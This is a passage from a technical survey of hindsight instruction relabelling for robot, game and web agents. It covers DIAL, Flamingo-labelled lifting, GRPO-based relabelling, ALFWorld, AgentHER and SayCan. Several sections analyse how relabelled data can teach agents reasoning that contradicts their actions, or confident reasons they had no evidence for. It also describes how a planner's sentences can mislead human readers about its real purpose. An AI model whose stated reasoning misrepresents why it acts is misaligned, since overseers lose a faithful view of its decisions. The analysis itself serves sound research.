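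Better labels probably don't explain this gain, because the speaker's words hardly matched the language of the instructions. Denamganaï and colleagues' lenient test counted a description as correct on colour if it contained the colour word of any object in view. The speaker passed 9% of the time on colour and never on shape. An extra training signal that linked words to images raised the colour figure to 33%, but the agent's success rate stayed at 27.2%. The game more likely helped by training the visual layers that the speaker, the listener and the agent share. A relabelling system can evidently improve an agent's performance even when its labels are mostly wrong, so success rates are weak evidence that the labels taught the agent any words.

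### Describers that come already trained

A vision-language model has learned to connect words and images from internet data, so it can describe an agent's attempts before the agent has succeeded at anything. Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Robotic Skill Acquisition via Instruction Augmentation with Vision-Language Models*, used one to add sentences to 80,000 demonstrations that people recorded by steering a robot in an office kitchen. The operators had followed 551 set commands, such as "pick coke can". Annotators looked at the first and last frames of 2,800 demonstrations and wrote two free-form instructions for each.

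With these instructions, Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a model that measures how well a text fits an image. CLIP then chose labels for the full set from 18,719 candidate sentences written by the annotators or by the language model GPT-3. Their system, DIAL, therefore can't compose a new description. Unlike HIGhER, it relabels demonstrations that already showed useful behaviour, and the extra sentences let the robot learn more from each of them, for instance that the can it picked up was the one on the left.

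Xiao and colleagues tested the robot on 60 instructions not used in training. A policy trained on the operators' commands and the human labels succeeded in 42.5% of 80 trials, and adding DIAL's labels raised this to 60.0%. Adding alternatives to the existing sentences that GPT-3 had proposed without reference to the images lowered the success rate to 30.0%, so more varied language helped only when it fit the recording.

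They also tried two ways of selecting CLIP's labels. One gave every demonstration a fixed number of labels, and the other kept only labels above a minimum probability, which left some demonstrations with none.

| Labels that DIAL kept | Number of labels | Accurate labels | Success on new instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best match for each demonstration | 80,000 | 68.0% | 50.0% |
| The best 3 | 240,000 | 65.3% | 48.8% |
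| The best 10 | 800,000 | 57.0% | 35.0% |
| Probability of at least 0.1 | 128,422 | 61.9% | 40.0% |
| Probability of at least 0.2 | 38,516 | 68.8% | 60.0% |
| Probability of at least 0.3 | 17,013 | 76.0% | 56.3% |

The largest set of labels did worse than no extra labels. The most accurate set led to 45 successes out of 80 (56.3%) and the best-performing set to 48 (60.0%), a difference that chance could easily produce. The accuracy figures are also rough, because they come from human ratings of a small sample. The table does suggest that a robot can learn from labels even when almost a third of them are wrong, and that having more labels doesn't make up for a much higher error rate.

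Sumers and colleagues examined label errors more closely in a simulated home. Their agent had learned to lift things from human recordings, but it had not learned the names of ten particular objects because they had removed every recording that mentioned any of them. They put the agent in a room with all ten objects, told it to "lift an object" and collected about 10,000 trajectories. They then gave the final image of each trajectory to Flamingo, a vision-language model, with the question "What is this object?" and used its answer as the instruction. They retrained the agent by imitation on the last five seconds of each trajectory. Finally, they told it to lift particular objects.

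| Labels used for retraining | Labels that contain the object's usual name | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None (before retraining) | – | 7.1% |
| Flamingo, no examples | 54.7% | 64.4% |
| Flamingo, 32 examples in the prompt | 77.2% | 52.9% |
| No examples, least confident half removed | – | 66.1% |
| 32 examples, least confident half removed | – | 78.6% |
| Perfect labels from the simulator | 100% | 97.9% |

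With perfect labels, the agent almost always lifted the right object, so the trajectories contained enough information and label errors account for most of the gap. But the set with more correct labels produced the worse agent, because its incorrect labels did more harm. Without examples in the prompt, Flamingo often named none of the ten objects. For instance, it called a racket "a ping pong paddle", which is a reasonable description but counted as incorrect. Nobody would later give the agent an instruction with that name, so the label wasted the attempt but did no harm. The 32 examples all used one of the ten names, and with them in the prompt Flamingo almost always answered with one of the ten, even when the object was hard to make out. In those cases it often named something in the background. The agent learned from these attempts that "lift a racket" can mean lifting something else while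 a racket is nearby.

Sumers and colleagues separate the two kinds of error with two measures:

- accuracy = correct labels / all trajectories
- precision = correct labels / labels that name one of the ten objects

Suppose a describer labels 100 attempts and gets 55 right, names the wrong object in 5 and writes something irrelevant for 40. Its accuracy is 55%, but its precision, which excludes the irrelevant labels, is 55/60, or 92%. A second describer gets 77 right and names the wrong object in the other 23, so its accuracy and precision are both 77%. The second describer is right more often overall, but an instruction that names one of the objects is more likely to be right if it comes from the first.

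Comparing the ten objects across the four sets of Flamingo labels gave 40 data points for testing whether precision or accuracy better predicts success. Each additional percentage point of precision was associated with 1.44 more percentage points of success, compared with only 0.16 for accuracy. All the data come from one model and one environment, so this nine-to-one ratio may not hold elsewhere. The stronger link with precision is consistent with the results for the kitchen robot, which did best when its describer did not label unclear recordings.

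### Why errors ruined one set of labels and not another

HIGhER's agent tolerated labels in which half the attributes were wrong, but labels that were right three times in four harmed the performance of the agent in the simulated home. A plausible explanation is that random errors average out, while confident, systematic errors teach a wrong meaning. This inference rests on two experiments that differ in much more than the type of error, and it holds up only partly.

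Suppose there are 600 walks, 100 to each of six flags, and a describer names the flag's colour correctly half the time and otherwise picks one of the other five colours at random. It labels 50 of the walks to the red flag "red", along with 10 of the walks to each other flag. An agent that always chooses the most common destination among walks labelled "red" will go to the red flag every time, because 50 is more than 10, so random errors average out for this agent. An exact imitator instead reproduces the proportions in its data. Only half of the 100 walks labelled "red" ended at the red flag, so it obeys "go to the red flag" half the time. Its success rate equals the precision of the label, even when the errors are random.

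Now suppose the describer makes no random errors but calls green flags "red". The label "red" then covers 100 walks to the red flag and 100 to the green one. Its precision is again 50%, so the exact imitator does no worse on this instruction than before. Systematic errors are worse for the agent that follows the majority, because the two flags are now tied and a few extra walks to the green flag would send it there every time.

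Labelling errors can also harm an imitating agent more when some objects are rarer than others. If an agent lifts 300 tables and 20 pears, and the describer mistakes 20 of the tables for pears, 94% of the labels are right but half the examples labelled "pear" are wrong. This may be why the agent that trained on labels with 77.2% accuracy succeeded only 52.9% of the time. If the errors were spread evenly, at least 77.2% of the examples for each instruction would be correct, and an agent that copied them exactly would succeed at least that often.

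Removing the least confident half of Flamingo's labels raised success from 52.9% to 78.6%. Many of the harmful errors were therefore in labels Flamingo had little confidence in, so the evidence does not support calling the errors "confident". The training data did not show which labels Flamingo was unsure of, so the agent could not give them less weight.

HIGhER's agent also had advantages unrelated to randomness. A corrupted label was often partly true. "Tiny dark blue key", written for a tiny light blue ball, still pairs the right object with "tiny" and "blue", and Cideron and colleagues calculated that 1.7 attributes were enough on average to single out an object in the grid. The agent also kept collecting real successes, for which it knew the right instruction. And if the environment did rescore the relabelled attempts, most of those with false labels were correctly stored in the buffer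 as failures. The imitating agent in the simulated home could learn the ten names only from Flamingo's labels.

Another experiment by Sumers and colleagues gives the best evidence that consistent errors teach a wrong meaning. They asked Flamingo whether objects were food or toys. The simulated food looked like plastic, and Flamingo often labelled it a toy. An agent trained on those labels carried out "lift a food" or "lift a toy" correctly 60.8% of the time, compared with about 50% for random lifting. When Flamingo was given 12 example images showing which category was meant, the agent's success rate rose to 82.8%. The examples helped because Flamingo could make out the objects but applied the words differently from the researchers. With the ten names, examples did harm because they could not make up for unclear images.

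A direct test would start with two copies of a perfectly labelled dataset and corrupt the same share of labels in each, one at random and the other by consistently confusing two objects, then train the same agent on each copy. Until someone makes this comparison, label precision for each instruction is a better guide to an imitator's success than how random the errors look.

### A describer that can decline to answer

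Xu and colleagues' method, Learning from Hindsight, includes the option of giving no label. It extends a reinforcement-learning algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). A robot tries one instruction several times, eight in most of their simulations, and GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. It then makes attempts above the average more likely and those below it less likely. If all the attempts fail, their rewards all equal the average, so the robot learns nothing from the group.

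When a group of eight attempts has an average reward below 0.8, Learning from Hindsight picks one failed attempt at random and gives a vision-language model the video and a list of the objects in the scene. The model must first decide whether the gripper touched anything, for instance by checking whether an object moved or its shadow changed. If not, it answers "Nothing" and the program discards the label. Otherwise it writes one short instruction for what the robot did, such as "put the tape in the bowl". The program then uses a separate query to judge all eight attempts against this instruction. "Yes" counts as a reward of 1, "no" as 0 and "unsure" as 0.5.

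Suppose three of the eight attempts put the tape in the bowl and five didn't. The average reward under the new instruction is 3/8, so the robot learns to repeat what the three did and to avoid what the five did. The five stay in the data as failures, which would not be possible if the robot were only imitating relabelled successes.

The second query also limits the damage from a false label. In one published example, the model incorrectly described a robot as pouring a wine bottle's contents into a bowl. If the check finds that none of the eight attempts did this, all the rewards are 0 and the group has no effect. But the same model writes the instruction and checks the attempts against it, so if it misinterprets the video, the mistake could pass both steps.

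The simulated tests used familiar scenes with changed tasks, in which the robot had to handle a different object or reach a different end state. Averaged over four sets of ten tasks, Learning from Hindsight reached GRPO's final level after 6 training steps instead of about 30, using roughly a fifth of the attempts. On the task "close the microwave", where the robot began with no successes, GRPO made no progress, while Learning from Hindsight reached 60% success by step 60. The robot first learned from attempts relabelled as "put the mug inside the microwave" or "pull the microwave door open". It later stopped confusing these tasks with its command, and by the time it closed the microwave in 94% of attempts, it no longer went for the mug when told to close the microwave.

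Xu and colleagues trained a real robot arm to "put the green container in the bowl", with a person judging whether each attempt had succeeded. After 160 attempts, the success rate had risen from 0% to 56% with Learning from Hindsight and to 22% with GRPO alone. They trained each method only once on the arm, so part of the gap may be luck. The simulated results are more reliable because each method had four runs.

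Xu and colleagues also tested which part of the method produces the gain. They found little improvement over GRPO from paraphrasing the original instruction without changing the rewards, from having the model score attempts at the original instruction, or from giving random rewards. In a stricter test on the microwave task, they shuffled the new instructions among the groups without changing the attempts or rewards, and success fell from 94% to 0%. The improvement, unlike ETHER's, therefore depends on instructions that match the behaviour. Simply imitating relabelled attempts did badly here. An adaptation of a 2023 algorithm for language models, also called hindsight instruction relabelling, reached 1.5% by step 20, compared with 22.8% for GRPO and 29.1% for Learning from Hindsight.

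Removing either option to decline also slowed learning. Without "Nothing", idle attempts were wrongly labelled as successes, and without "unsure", the model had to judge videos that didn't show the outcome clearly. Removing the list of objects had a similar effect. Relabelling every group was worse than relabelling only those below the 0.8 threshold. A describer about an eighth the size kept most of the gain. This suggests that, with these safeguards, the describer doesn't have to be the best available, though the comparison covers only one set of tasks.

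One source of error remains even when every label is right. The robot chose its movements under the commanded instruction g, while the update treats them as attempts at the hindsight instruction g′. The exact correction multiplies together, for every step up to the current one, the ratio

π(a | o, g′) / π(a | o, g),

which measures how much more or less likely the movement would have been under the new instruction. The typical ratio for a single step was 0.94, which looks harmless. But multiplying 0.94 by itself 436 times gives about 1.9 × 10⁻¹², and this was the median product in the robot's attempts. About 17% of the products were so small that the computer rounded them to zero, and the largest tenth carried 69% of the total weight. A few attempts would therefore decide nearly everything the robot learned from relabelling. With the exact correction, the robot did worse than with GRPO alone.

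Xu and colleagues therefore correct each step only for its own ratio and ignore how the instruction affected earlier steps. The resulting bias is small when both instructions call for similar movements, as with putting the tape or the green container in the bowl. It should be larger when a robot told to close the microwave gets the label "pull the microwave door open", which calls for the opposite movement, but the robot still learned to close the microwave.

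## What happens when the trajectory already contains the agent's reasoning?

The agents discussed so far left a record of what they saw and did. The record of a language-model agent, which acts by producing text, often also includes its reasoning. Before it clicks a link or opens a drawer, it may write a sentence or two, which researchers call a thought. Suppose such an agent is told "Go to the blue flag". It writes "The blue flag is on the left, so I'll turn left", turns left and arrives at the red flag. A describer can change the instruction to "Go to the red flag", which fits the agent's path but not its thought about the blue flag.

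### An early version without any reasoning

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers*, applied relabelling to language models before this problem arose. Their algorithm is the second one with the name hindsight instruction relabelling. The model answers a question under the instruction "Generate a correct answer to this problem", and a program compares the answer with the known solution. If the answer is wrong, the program changes one word of the instruction. One of the test questions concerns three golfers, of whom Eve finished above Amy and Eli below her. If the model names Amy as the last of the three, relabelling has this effect:

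| | Instruction | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Generate a correct answer to this problem | Who finished last? | Amy |
| After | Generate a wrong answer to this problem | Who finished last? | Amy |

The model then trains by imitation on both its correct answers and its relabelled mistakes. An extra loss term makes each answer more probable under its own question and instruction than under the other question-instruction pairs in the batch, so that the model doesn't learn to ignore the instruction.

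Zhang and colleagues tested relabelling on FLAN-T5-large, a small language model, across 12 reasoning tasks. Its published scores average about 68%, compared with 56% when the model imitated only its correct answers and 64% when it trained on the known solutions. Relabelling doesn't explain all of the improvement, since removing a term that keeps the model's answers varied cut the score on a geometric shapes task from 90% to 47%. The work is now mainly of historical interest, and an adaptation of it did badly in Xu and colleagues' robot simulations.

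The outputs in these tasks are only answers, such as a letter or a number, so nothing in them contradicts the new instruction. If the model had explained its answer, relabelling would have paired a sincere attempt to work out who finished last with an instruction to get it wrong.

### Finding every goal in an attempt

Li and colleagues developed Hindsight Supervised Learning for agents that act over many steps. Their main test is ALFWorld, a simulated home in which the agent types commands such as "take mug 1 from coffeemachine 1" and reads the result. The agent is a language model with one billion parameters, and the describer is one with 70 billion. The describer is given the six types of task in ALFWorld. It works through the record step by step, tracks where the agent is and what it is carrying, and lists every goal the agent has achieved. In one example, the agent should have cooled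 a cup and put it in a cabinet, but it put a mug in the fridge instead. Each goal on the list becomes a separate training example, which ends at the step where the agent achieved that goal.

Many actions in such an example served some other purpose. The agent may have walked to the microwave before it picked up the mug. The describer therefore goes through the record again and gives each action a mark z_t, which is 1 if the action was necessary for the new goal and 0 if it was not. The loss for a relabelled example with T actions is

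L′ = −(1/T) Σ_t z_t · log π(a_t | τ_{<t}, o_t, g′),

where g′ is the new instruction, o_t is the current observation and τ_{<t} is everything that happened earlier. An action with z_t = 0 drops out of the loss, so the agent does not learn to imitate it. It does stay in τ_{<t}, and the agent reads it as part of the history when it learns the later actions. In other words, the agent learns to pick up the mug after a pointless trip to the microwave, but not to make the trip.

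Training combines this loss with the usual imitation loss on expert demonstrations, L_demo:

L = 0.3 · L′ + 0.7 · L_demo.

Easy goals turn up more often than hard ones, so the method also weights relabelled examples when choosing among them. If n of an example's T actions were relevant, its weight is (n/T)^0.8 · n. An example with three actions, all relevant, has a weight of 3, one with eight relevant actions out of ten has 6.7, and one with four out of twenty has 1.1. The formula favours long tasks that the agent completed with few irrelevant actions. After every update, the agent makes 18 new attempts, and the program keeps only the latest 100 relabelled examples, so the data follow the agent's current behaviour.

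Li and colleagues derive the mask and the weights from a bound on how far the agent's choices can differ from an expert's. The bound tightens as the relabelled actions get closer to what an expert would do and the relabelled goals cover more of the expert's situations. For 40-step attempts, it multiplies the remaining errors by at least 78, but the difference it limits can't exceed 1, so it is more useful for designing the method than as a guarantee.

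The results in rooms that the agent had not seen during training are as follows:

| Training | Success with 800 demonstrations | Success with over 3,200 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 55.2% | 78.4% |
| With Hindsight Supervised Learning | 83.6% | 97.8% |
| The same, without the weights | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| The same, without the mask | 58.2% | 90.3% |
| Relabelling only the final goal of failed attempts | 67.9% | 70.2% |

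The unrounded figures for the full set of demonstrations are 78.36% and 97.76%. The averages over three runs were 75.87% and 96.27%, so the gain does not depend on one lucky run. With 800 demonstrations, nearly all of the gain disappeared when the agent also imitated the irrelevant actions. Li and colleagues explain that a weaker agent often goes back and forth, for instance by visiting the same cupboard repeatedly.

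When the agent had the full set of demonstrations, relabelling only the final goal of its failures, as earlier methods did, gave worse results than using the demonstrations alone. A strong agent has few failures to relabel, which explains why the method stopped helping but not why it made the results worse. Part of the drop may be noise, since the results for demonstrations alone varied by about four points between runs.

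Describing was also much easier than acting. The 70-billion-parameter model succeeded in only 20.9% of the unseen rooms when it controlled the agent. Li and colleagues checked 200 of its relabelled examples by hand and found that 180 (90%) were correct. The comparison slightly favours describing, because the model could choose from the list of possible goals when relabelling, but the gap is very wide.

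Murty and colleagues' BAGEL (2024) also uses a language model to label and filter the agent's attempts, but it produces a fixed dataset before training. In Li and colleagues' comparison, BAGEL used the same describer as their method and averaged 87.06% in unseen rooms over three runs. Li and colleagues attribute their method's advantage of about nine points to labelling new attempts throughout training. But their method also extracts several goals from each attempt, while BAGEL assumes one, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these two differences.

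ALFWorld leaves little room for further comparisons of this kind. In *RELACE*, Chakrabarti and Indurthi (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 96.35% by reinforcement learning, without changing any instructions. Relabelling helped less on WebShop, a simulated online shop where each attempt ends with one purchase and can satisfy only one goal. It raised the average score there from 63.8 to 67.0 out of 100.

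### Goals that the agent seldom reaches by accident

One of the 20 incorrect labels was "put a cool tomato in fridge". The agent had picked up a tomato and cooled it using the fridge, but the record ended with the tomato still in its hand. The describer had labelled an unfinished task as if it were complete. An agent that learns from such a label may stop one step too early.

Correct labels caused a different problem, because they mostly described what the agent found easy. In the runs with 800 demonstrations, the most common relabelled goal was to put an object somewhere, and the agent learned to do this perfectly. Examining an object under a lamp made up less than 5% of the labels, since an agent rarely picks something up and switches on a lamp by chance. The agent succeeded on 54.85% of those tasks, the lowest rate of the six task types. The weights are meant to counter this imbalance,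 but they only change how often the agent trains on existing examples and cannot add new ones.

In *Learning Instruction-Following Policies through Open-Ended Instruction Relabeling with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran into a related problem in Craftax, a survival game similar to Minecraft. Their agent is a network that chooses among 17 actions and writes no text. A language model, Qwen3-8B, reads a transcript of each attempt and proposes instructions that fit it. A second model turns the instruction and a description of each step into lists of numbers, and a step counts as a success if the two lists are similar enough. The agent succeeded 33.1% of the time on average across the game's 22 built-in tasks, while the same learner given the game's true rewards for those tasks averaged 18.2%. The agent also learned to make a wooden pickaxe, which the version given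 true rewards hardly ever managed.

The learner with true rewards was better at "wake up", however, with a success rate of 90.5%. The relabelling system stores only ten instructions at a time, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the agent forgets those that seldom come up. Lowering the threshold for the similarity test sped up early learning but later held the agent back, probably because it rewarded half-finished tasks, much like the label for the tomato.

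Relabelling may also produce goals that an agent shouldn't learn. Li and colleagues point out that the standard benchmarks treat all goals as equally valuable and safe, and they suggest filtering out malicious goals before training.

### Relabelling failures on the web

Ding (2026), in *AgentHER*, a single-author preprint, relabels the failures of agents that operate websites and call online services. An older model, GPT-3.5-turbo, produced 3,000 failed and 500 successful attempts at tasks in WebArena, a set of working copies of websites such as a shop and a code-hosting service. The record of each attempt consists of thoughts, actions and observations, and relabelling takes four stages:

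1. A detector sorts the failures by type. It discards attempts that left nothing to describe, along with those that contain major errors, such as invented observations or contradictory reasoning.
2. An extractor lists the facts that the agent found and the things it achieved, using only what the observations support.
3. A language model, GPT-4o mini, writes a new request that these results would satisfy. A second model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, checks the request against the record. Each gives a confidence score between 0 and 1.
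4. A program converts the accepted pairs into training data.

Ding chose two models from different developers because asking one model the same question twice would not give an independent opinion. Normally both models' scores must reach a threshold, and 0.5 worked best. After three failed attempts to write a request, a fallback can still accept one that the second model never approved if the first model's confidence is at least 80% of the threshold.

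Human annotators judged 5.9% of the accepted WebArena requests invalid when only the first model checked them, and 2.9% when both did. These percentages correspond to about 10 requests out of 169 and 4 out of 137, so the second judge probably helps, but nobody should rely on the exact size of the effect. Ding also calculates how much harm the remaining errors could do. If a share p of the labels is valid, a valid label adds Δ to performance and an invalid one subtracts at most ε, the expected gain is at least

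p · Δ − (1 − p) · ε.

At p = 0.971, the gain remains positive unless an invalid label does more than 33 times as much harm as a valid one does good. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that every valid pair is harmless, whatever the thoughts in it are about.

Qwen2.5-7B, trained on the successful attempts alone, completed 17.8% of 200 WebArena tasks not used to collect the data. Adding the relabelled failures raised this to 26.5%. GPT-4o improved from 22.3% to 29.9%, and Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.1 8B gained about eight points each. On ToolBench, a test of agents that call online services, the four models gained between 7.6 and 11.4 points. All four models date from 2024, so the gain for current models is unknown.

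Matching the request to the behaviour accounts for only part of the improvement. When Ding paired the failed attempts with random requests, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 20.4%, which is 2.6 points above training on successes alone and nearly a third of the full gain. The model presumably learned something general about operating websites from the mislabelled attempts, as the agent in Denamganaï and colleagues' grid world seems to have done.

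### An accepted label with the wrong final answer

One published example shows what remains in a trajectory after its request is changed. An agent on a code-hosting site had to list the user's open issues that nobody had updated in the last 30 days. It found 11 open issues, filtered for those updated within the 30 days, which left 8, and reported that there were 8 open issues and no stale ones. By these numbers, three issues should have matched the request, so the agent appears to have misinterpreted the filter's results. Ding instead classifies the failure as a case in which no issue met the condition.

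The new request is for all the user's open issues, with their labels and dates. Both judges accepted it because the observations contain the 11 issues and the required details. In its final answer, however, the agent still mentions 8 issues and says that none is stale. A model that imitates this pair learns to answer a request for a complete list with an incomplete count and an unrequested remark about staleness. The example shows that a label can pass both checks even when the agent's own words do not fit it.

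### Thoughts written for another goal

The example contains actions and an answer but no thoughts. Suppose that, before filtering, the agent had written "I need the issues that nobody has touched for a month". This would be a good reason for the next action under the old request, but it would make no sense under the new one.

Ding keeps such thoughts. The method changes only the goal, and the model learns to imitate a reply that includes the agent's reasoning, reconstructed from the record. The program that assembles this reply doesn't call a language model, so it presumably copies the thoughts without adapting them to the new request. The detector removes contradictory reasoning, but a coherent thought about the old goal would pass. The second judge checks the claims in the new request against the observations, and its instructions don't mention the thoughts.

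Ding, and Li and colleagues, both measured how often agents succeed and how often labels are right. Neither measured whether a trained agent's thoughts match its instruction, or whether its actions depend on those thoughts. We can therefore only infer what a model would learn about reasons from the training data.

An agent might learn "Go to the red flag" from 100 walks. In 70 of them, an expert wrote "I'm going to the red flag" and went there. The other 30 are relabelled failures, in which the agent wrote "I'm going to the blue flag" but ended up at the red one. The label is true of all 100 walks. If the agent imitates them exactly, it will reach the red flag every time, but 30% of the time it will first write that it is going to the blue flag. A test that measures only success would not reveal this problem.

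The same agent also learns from demonstrations of "Go to the blue flag", in which the announcement is true. It has therefore seen the sentence "I'm going to the blue flag" before walks to each flag, and only the instruction distinguishes them. It can learn from this to ignore its own thoughts when it acts. A real model might instead continue to act on them. The misplaced thought would then send it to the blue flag, and its success rate would fall. The outcome probably depends on how many examples of each kind it sees.

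Ding adds a second form of training that should strengthen the mismatch. Direct preference optimisation normally teaches a model to prefer one reply to another for the same request. Ding keeps the reply fixed and compares two requests. With τ for the whole record, g for the old request and g′ for the new one, training increases

log [π(τ | g′) / π_ref(τ | g′)] − log [π(τ | g) / π_ref(τ | g)],

where π_ref is the model before training. By Ding's definition, τ includes the thoughts. The sentence about issues that nobody has touched for a month should therefore become more probable under the request that doesn't mention age, relative to the request that does. Leaving this step out reduced the success rate of Qwen2.5-7B from 26.5% to 24.0%, so whatever it does to the reasoning, it helped the agent complete tasks.

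The mismatch may be mild in practice. About 63% of the WebArena failures were either incomplete or violated one condition of the request, and these types of failure benefited most from relabelling. A relabelled request often omits only the condition that the agent missed, so most thoughts about how to find the list of issues would still make sense. In the flag example, by contrast, the two goals have nothing in common and every thought about the destination is wrong.

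#### Leaving the thoughts out of the loss

Alternatively, the mask in Hindsight Supervised Learning could also cover thoughts, so that the agent would no longer learn to say it is heading for the blue flag while going to the red one. Li and colleagues do not apply their method to reasoning. They define a trajectory as observations and actions, and their examples contain no thoughts.

But if the masked thought stays in the history, as masked actions do, the agent still learns to turn towards the red flag after reading that it wants the blue one, so it again learns to act against its thoughts. Deleting the thought from the history avoids this, but the agent then learns from these examples to act without giving a reason. Success dropped sharply without the mask, which shows that imitating actions meant for another goal can hurt performance. It is reasonable to suspect that imitating such thoughts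 can too, but this extrapolates from the result for actions.

#### Writing new thoughts

A describer could also write new reasons to fit the new goal. In the flag example, it would replace the thought with "The red flag is on the left, so I'll turn left". The instruction, reason and action would then agree, and an agent that imitates the example would learn to give a relevant reason before acting.

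But the agent turned left because it was looking for the blue flag, not for the reason given in the new sentence. A describer that is given the end of the walk may also mention things the agent had no evidence for at the time. If the red flag was still hidden behind a wall, "The red flag is on the left" would be true but unsupported by anything the agent had seen. An agent that imitates many such sentences could learn to state guesses as facts. When a poor decision led to the flag by luck, the describer would also have to invent a good reason for it.

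Ding comes closest to testing whether it is better to keep an agent's thoughts or rewrite them. Hu and colleagues' ECHO (2025) lets a language model rewrite both the goal and the steps of an attempt, and Ding used these rewritten attempts as training data. Qwen2.5-7B trained on them reached 21.6% on WebArena, compared with 26.5% for AgentHER. Ding suggests that rewriting can amplify reasoning errors. The result is weak evidence about the thoughts themselves, however, because the methods differ in other ways. Without preference optimisation, AgentHER's score falls to 24.0%, which roughly halves the gap. The two methods also filter the data differently, ECHO can change the actions along with the reasoning, and the ECHO version is Ding's own adaptation of a method meant for use while an agent is running.

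#### Trying the new goal, or keeping the old one

In *Improving Language Agents through BREW*, Kirtania, Biyani and colleagues (2025) instead ask a language model to write a task that a failed attempt would have solved, then have the agent attempt that task from the beginning. Any reasoning in the new attempt responds to the new goal, and the agent produces it before it knows the outcome. This is the only one of these approaches in which the agent's thoughts and actions both respond to the instruction they are paired with.

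About half of the failed attempts became successes in this way. The tasks were supposed to match what the agent had already done, so in the other half either the description was wrong or the agent could not repeat its behaviour. A second attempt therefore also tests the label, but it requires another run and an environment to run in. Kirtania and colleagues use the results to write notes that the agent consults later. They do not train the model's weights, so their experiments can't show what a model would learn from reasoning produced this way.

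Chakrabarti and Indurthi avoid the conflict by leaving the instruction unchanged. Their method compares how probable each recorded action was in its original context with how probable it becomes when how the attempt ended is added to that context. Actions that become more probable receive more of the credit for a success. The model then trains on each action in its original context, including the instruction the agent was following. The drawback is that an agent told to go to the blue flag gets no credit for reaching the red one. They also caution that their weights measure "retrospective relevance rather than causal contribution". An action or a thought can look sensible in hindsight without having helped.

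## How does a planner's sentence become action?

A follower trained on relabelled attempts can carry out an instruction, but something still has to choose the instruction. Jiang and colleagues use a second, upper policy for this. The lower policy can push a red ball to the left of a purple one when instructed to, but their larger tasks need many such pushes. In one, the agent has to line the balls up by colour. In another, it has to arrange them so that ten statements about pairs of balls are all true. The agent earns a reward only when the whole arrangement is correct.

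The upper policy observes the table and picks one of 80 instructions, or one of 240 in a version with more varied objects. The lower policy follows that instruction for five steps, and then the upper policy picks another, whether or not the first has been achieved. The upper policy also learns by Q-learning. Picking from a list is a simplification, and Jiang and colleagues also tried a language model that composes the instructions. Its early results were promising, but there were serious difficulties.

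The two-level agent solved all three tasks in the simpler version when it was given exact positions, using the same lower policy each time. An ordinary Q-learner without levels solved two of them, and two earlier hierarchical methods that don't use language made no real progress on any.

### What separate training does to the words

Jiang and colleagues train the two levels separately so that one lower policy can serve several upper ones. Separate training also means that "The red ball is to the left of the purple ball" keeps producing roughly that arrangement whatever task the upper policy is learning, though they don't discuss this. The lower policy's reward for a sentence comes from the goal predicate, and the upper policy's reward, which comes from the finished task, never reaches the lower policy.

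If the task reward alone trained both levels together, nothing would tie the words to their usual meaning. The sentence about the red and purple balls could end up triggering a push on the green one, and the agent would receive the same reward as long as both levels used the sentence consistently. Also rewarding the lower policy through the goal predicate would limit this drift, though how much would depend on the balance between the two rewards.

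But separate training fixes only what the lower policy does with a sentence. The upper policy doesn't read the words. It treats the 80 sentences on the list as numbered options, estimates a value for each, and learns what tends to happen after it issues each one. Suppose the lower policy, when told to get the red ball behind the blue one, usually knocks the green ball aside on the way. If the task requires the green ball to be out of the way, the upper policy can learn to issue the sentence about the red ball. The lower policy would be using the words correctly, but a person who read the sentence would be wrong about what the upper policy was using it for.

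### Choosing a sentence that the robot can carry out

A language model can replace the learned upper policy because it can already predict fairly well which steps make up a household task. But it may suggest steps the robot can't carry out. Asked to help with a spilled drink, it might recommend a vacuum cleaner in a kitchen that doesn't have one. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) addressed this problem with SayCan, the system described in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*. SayCan is now old, but it assesses separately whether a step would help and whether it would work, which later systems tend to merge.

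SayCan has a fixed set of skills, each with a short name such as "pick up the sponge". The language model does not write a plan freely. It gives the probability that each skill's name would come next in an answer to the user's request. A value function, trained by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, then estimates from the camera image whether the skill would succeed now. With i for the user's instruction, s for the current state and ℓ for the name of a skill, the score is

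p(ℓ | i) · p(success | s, ℓ).

The robot carries out the skill with the highest score. SayCan then adds the skill's name to the language model's prompt and scores all the skills again, repeating this until "done" scores highest.

Suppose a user says "I spilled my drink, can you help?" and no sponge is in view. With three skills and invented numbers, the scores might be:

| Skill | Useful, according to the language model | Likely to succeed, according to the value function | Score |
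|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.030 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Go to the table | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 |

The language model rates "pick up the sponge" highest, but the robot can't pick up something that isn't there, so it looks for a sponge first. Going to the table would be the safest choice but would do little about the spill. Once the sponge is in view, the value function's estimate for picking it up might rise to 0.85. If the language model's estimate stayed at 0.60, the score would rise to 0.51.

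Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions, using PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters. A plan counted as correct if two of three human raters agreed that the chosen skills would fulfil the instruction. Raters judged the robot's behaviour separately.

| Setting | Correct plan | Instruction carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Mock kitchen, where the robot's skills were trained | 84% | 74% |
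| Real office kitchen | 81% | 60% |
| Mock kitchen, without the value functions | 67% | – |

The value functions helped most with instructions given when part of the task was already done, which is when a planner most needs to know the state of the room. For example, a robot told to put a can on the counter might already be holding it. The value functions raised the share of correct plans for these instructions from 18% to 64%.

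For about one instruction in five in the real kitchen, SayCan produced a correct list of sentences but the robot failed to carry them out. The gap widened when Ahn and colleagues added skills for using a drawer. All 21 plans were correct, but the robot carried out only 33% of them. SayCan also adds a skill's name to its list whether or not the skill worked. If the sponge slips out of the gripper, the text still includes "pick up the sponge" as a completed step, and only the value functions can steer the next choice away from the mistake.

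The success estimates have another weakness. Ahn and colleagues used imitation to train the policies that moved the robot, because policies trained that way succeeded more often, but they took the value functions from reinforcement learning in a simulator. The third column of the example therefore estimates how well a different learner would do. Errors in these estimates accounted for 35% of SayCan's failures, and errors by the language model for the other 65%.

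In SayCan, people chose the skill names in advance, and raters watched videos of the robot's attempts to judge whether it had performed the named skill. SayCan uses no hindsight instructions, so an attempt at "pick up the apple" that ended with a can in the gripper would have counted as a failure.

### Planners that write their own sentences

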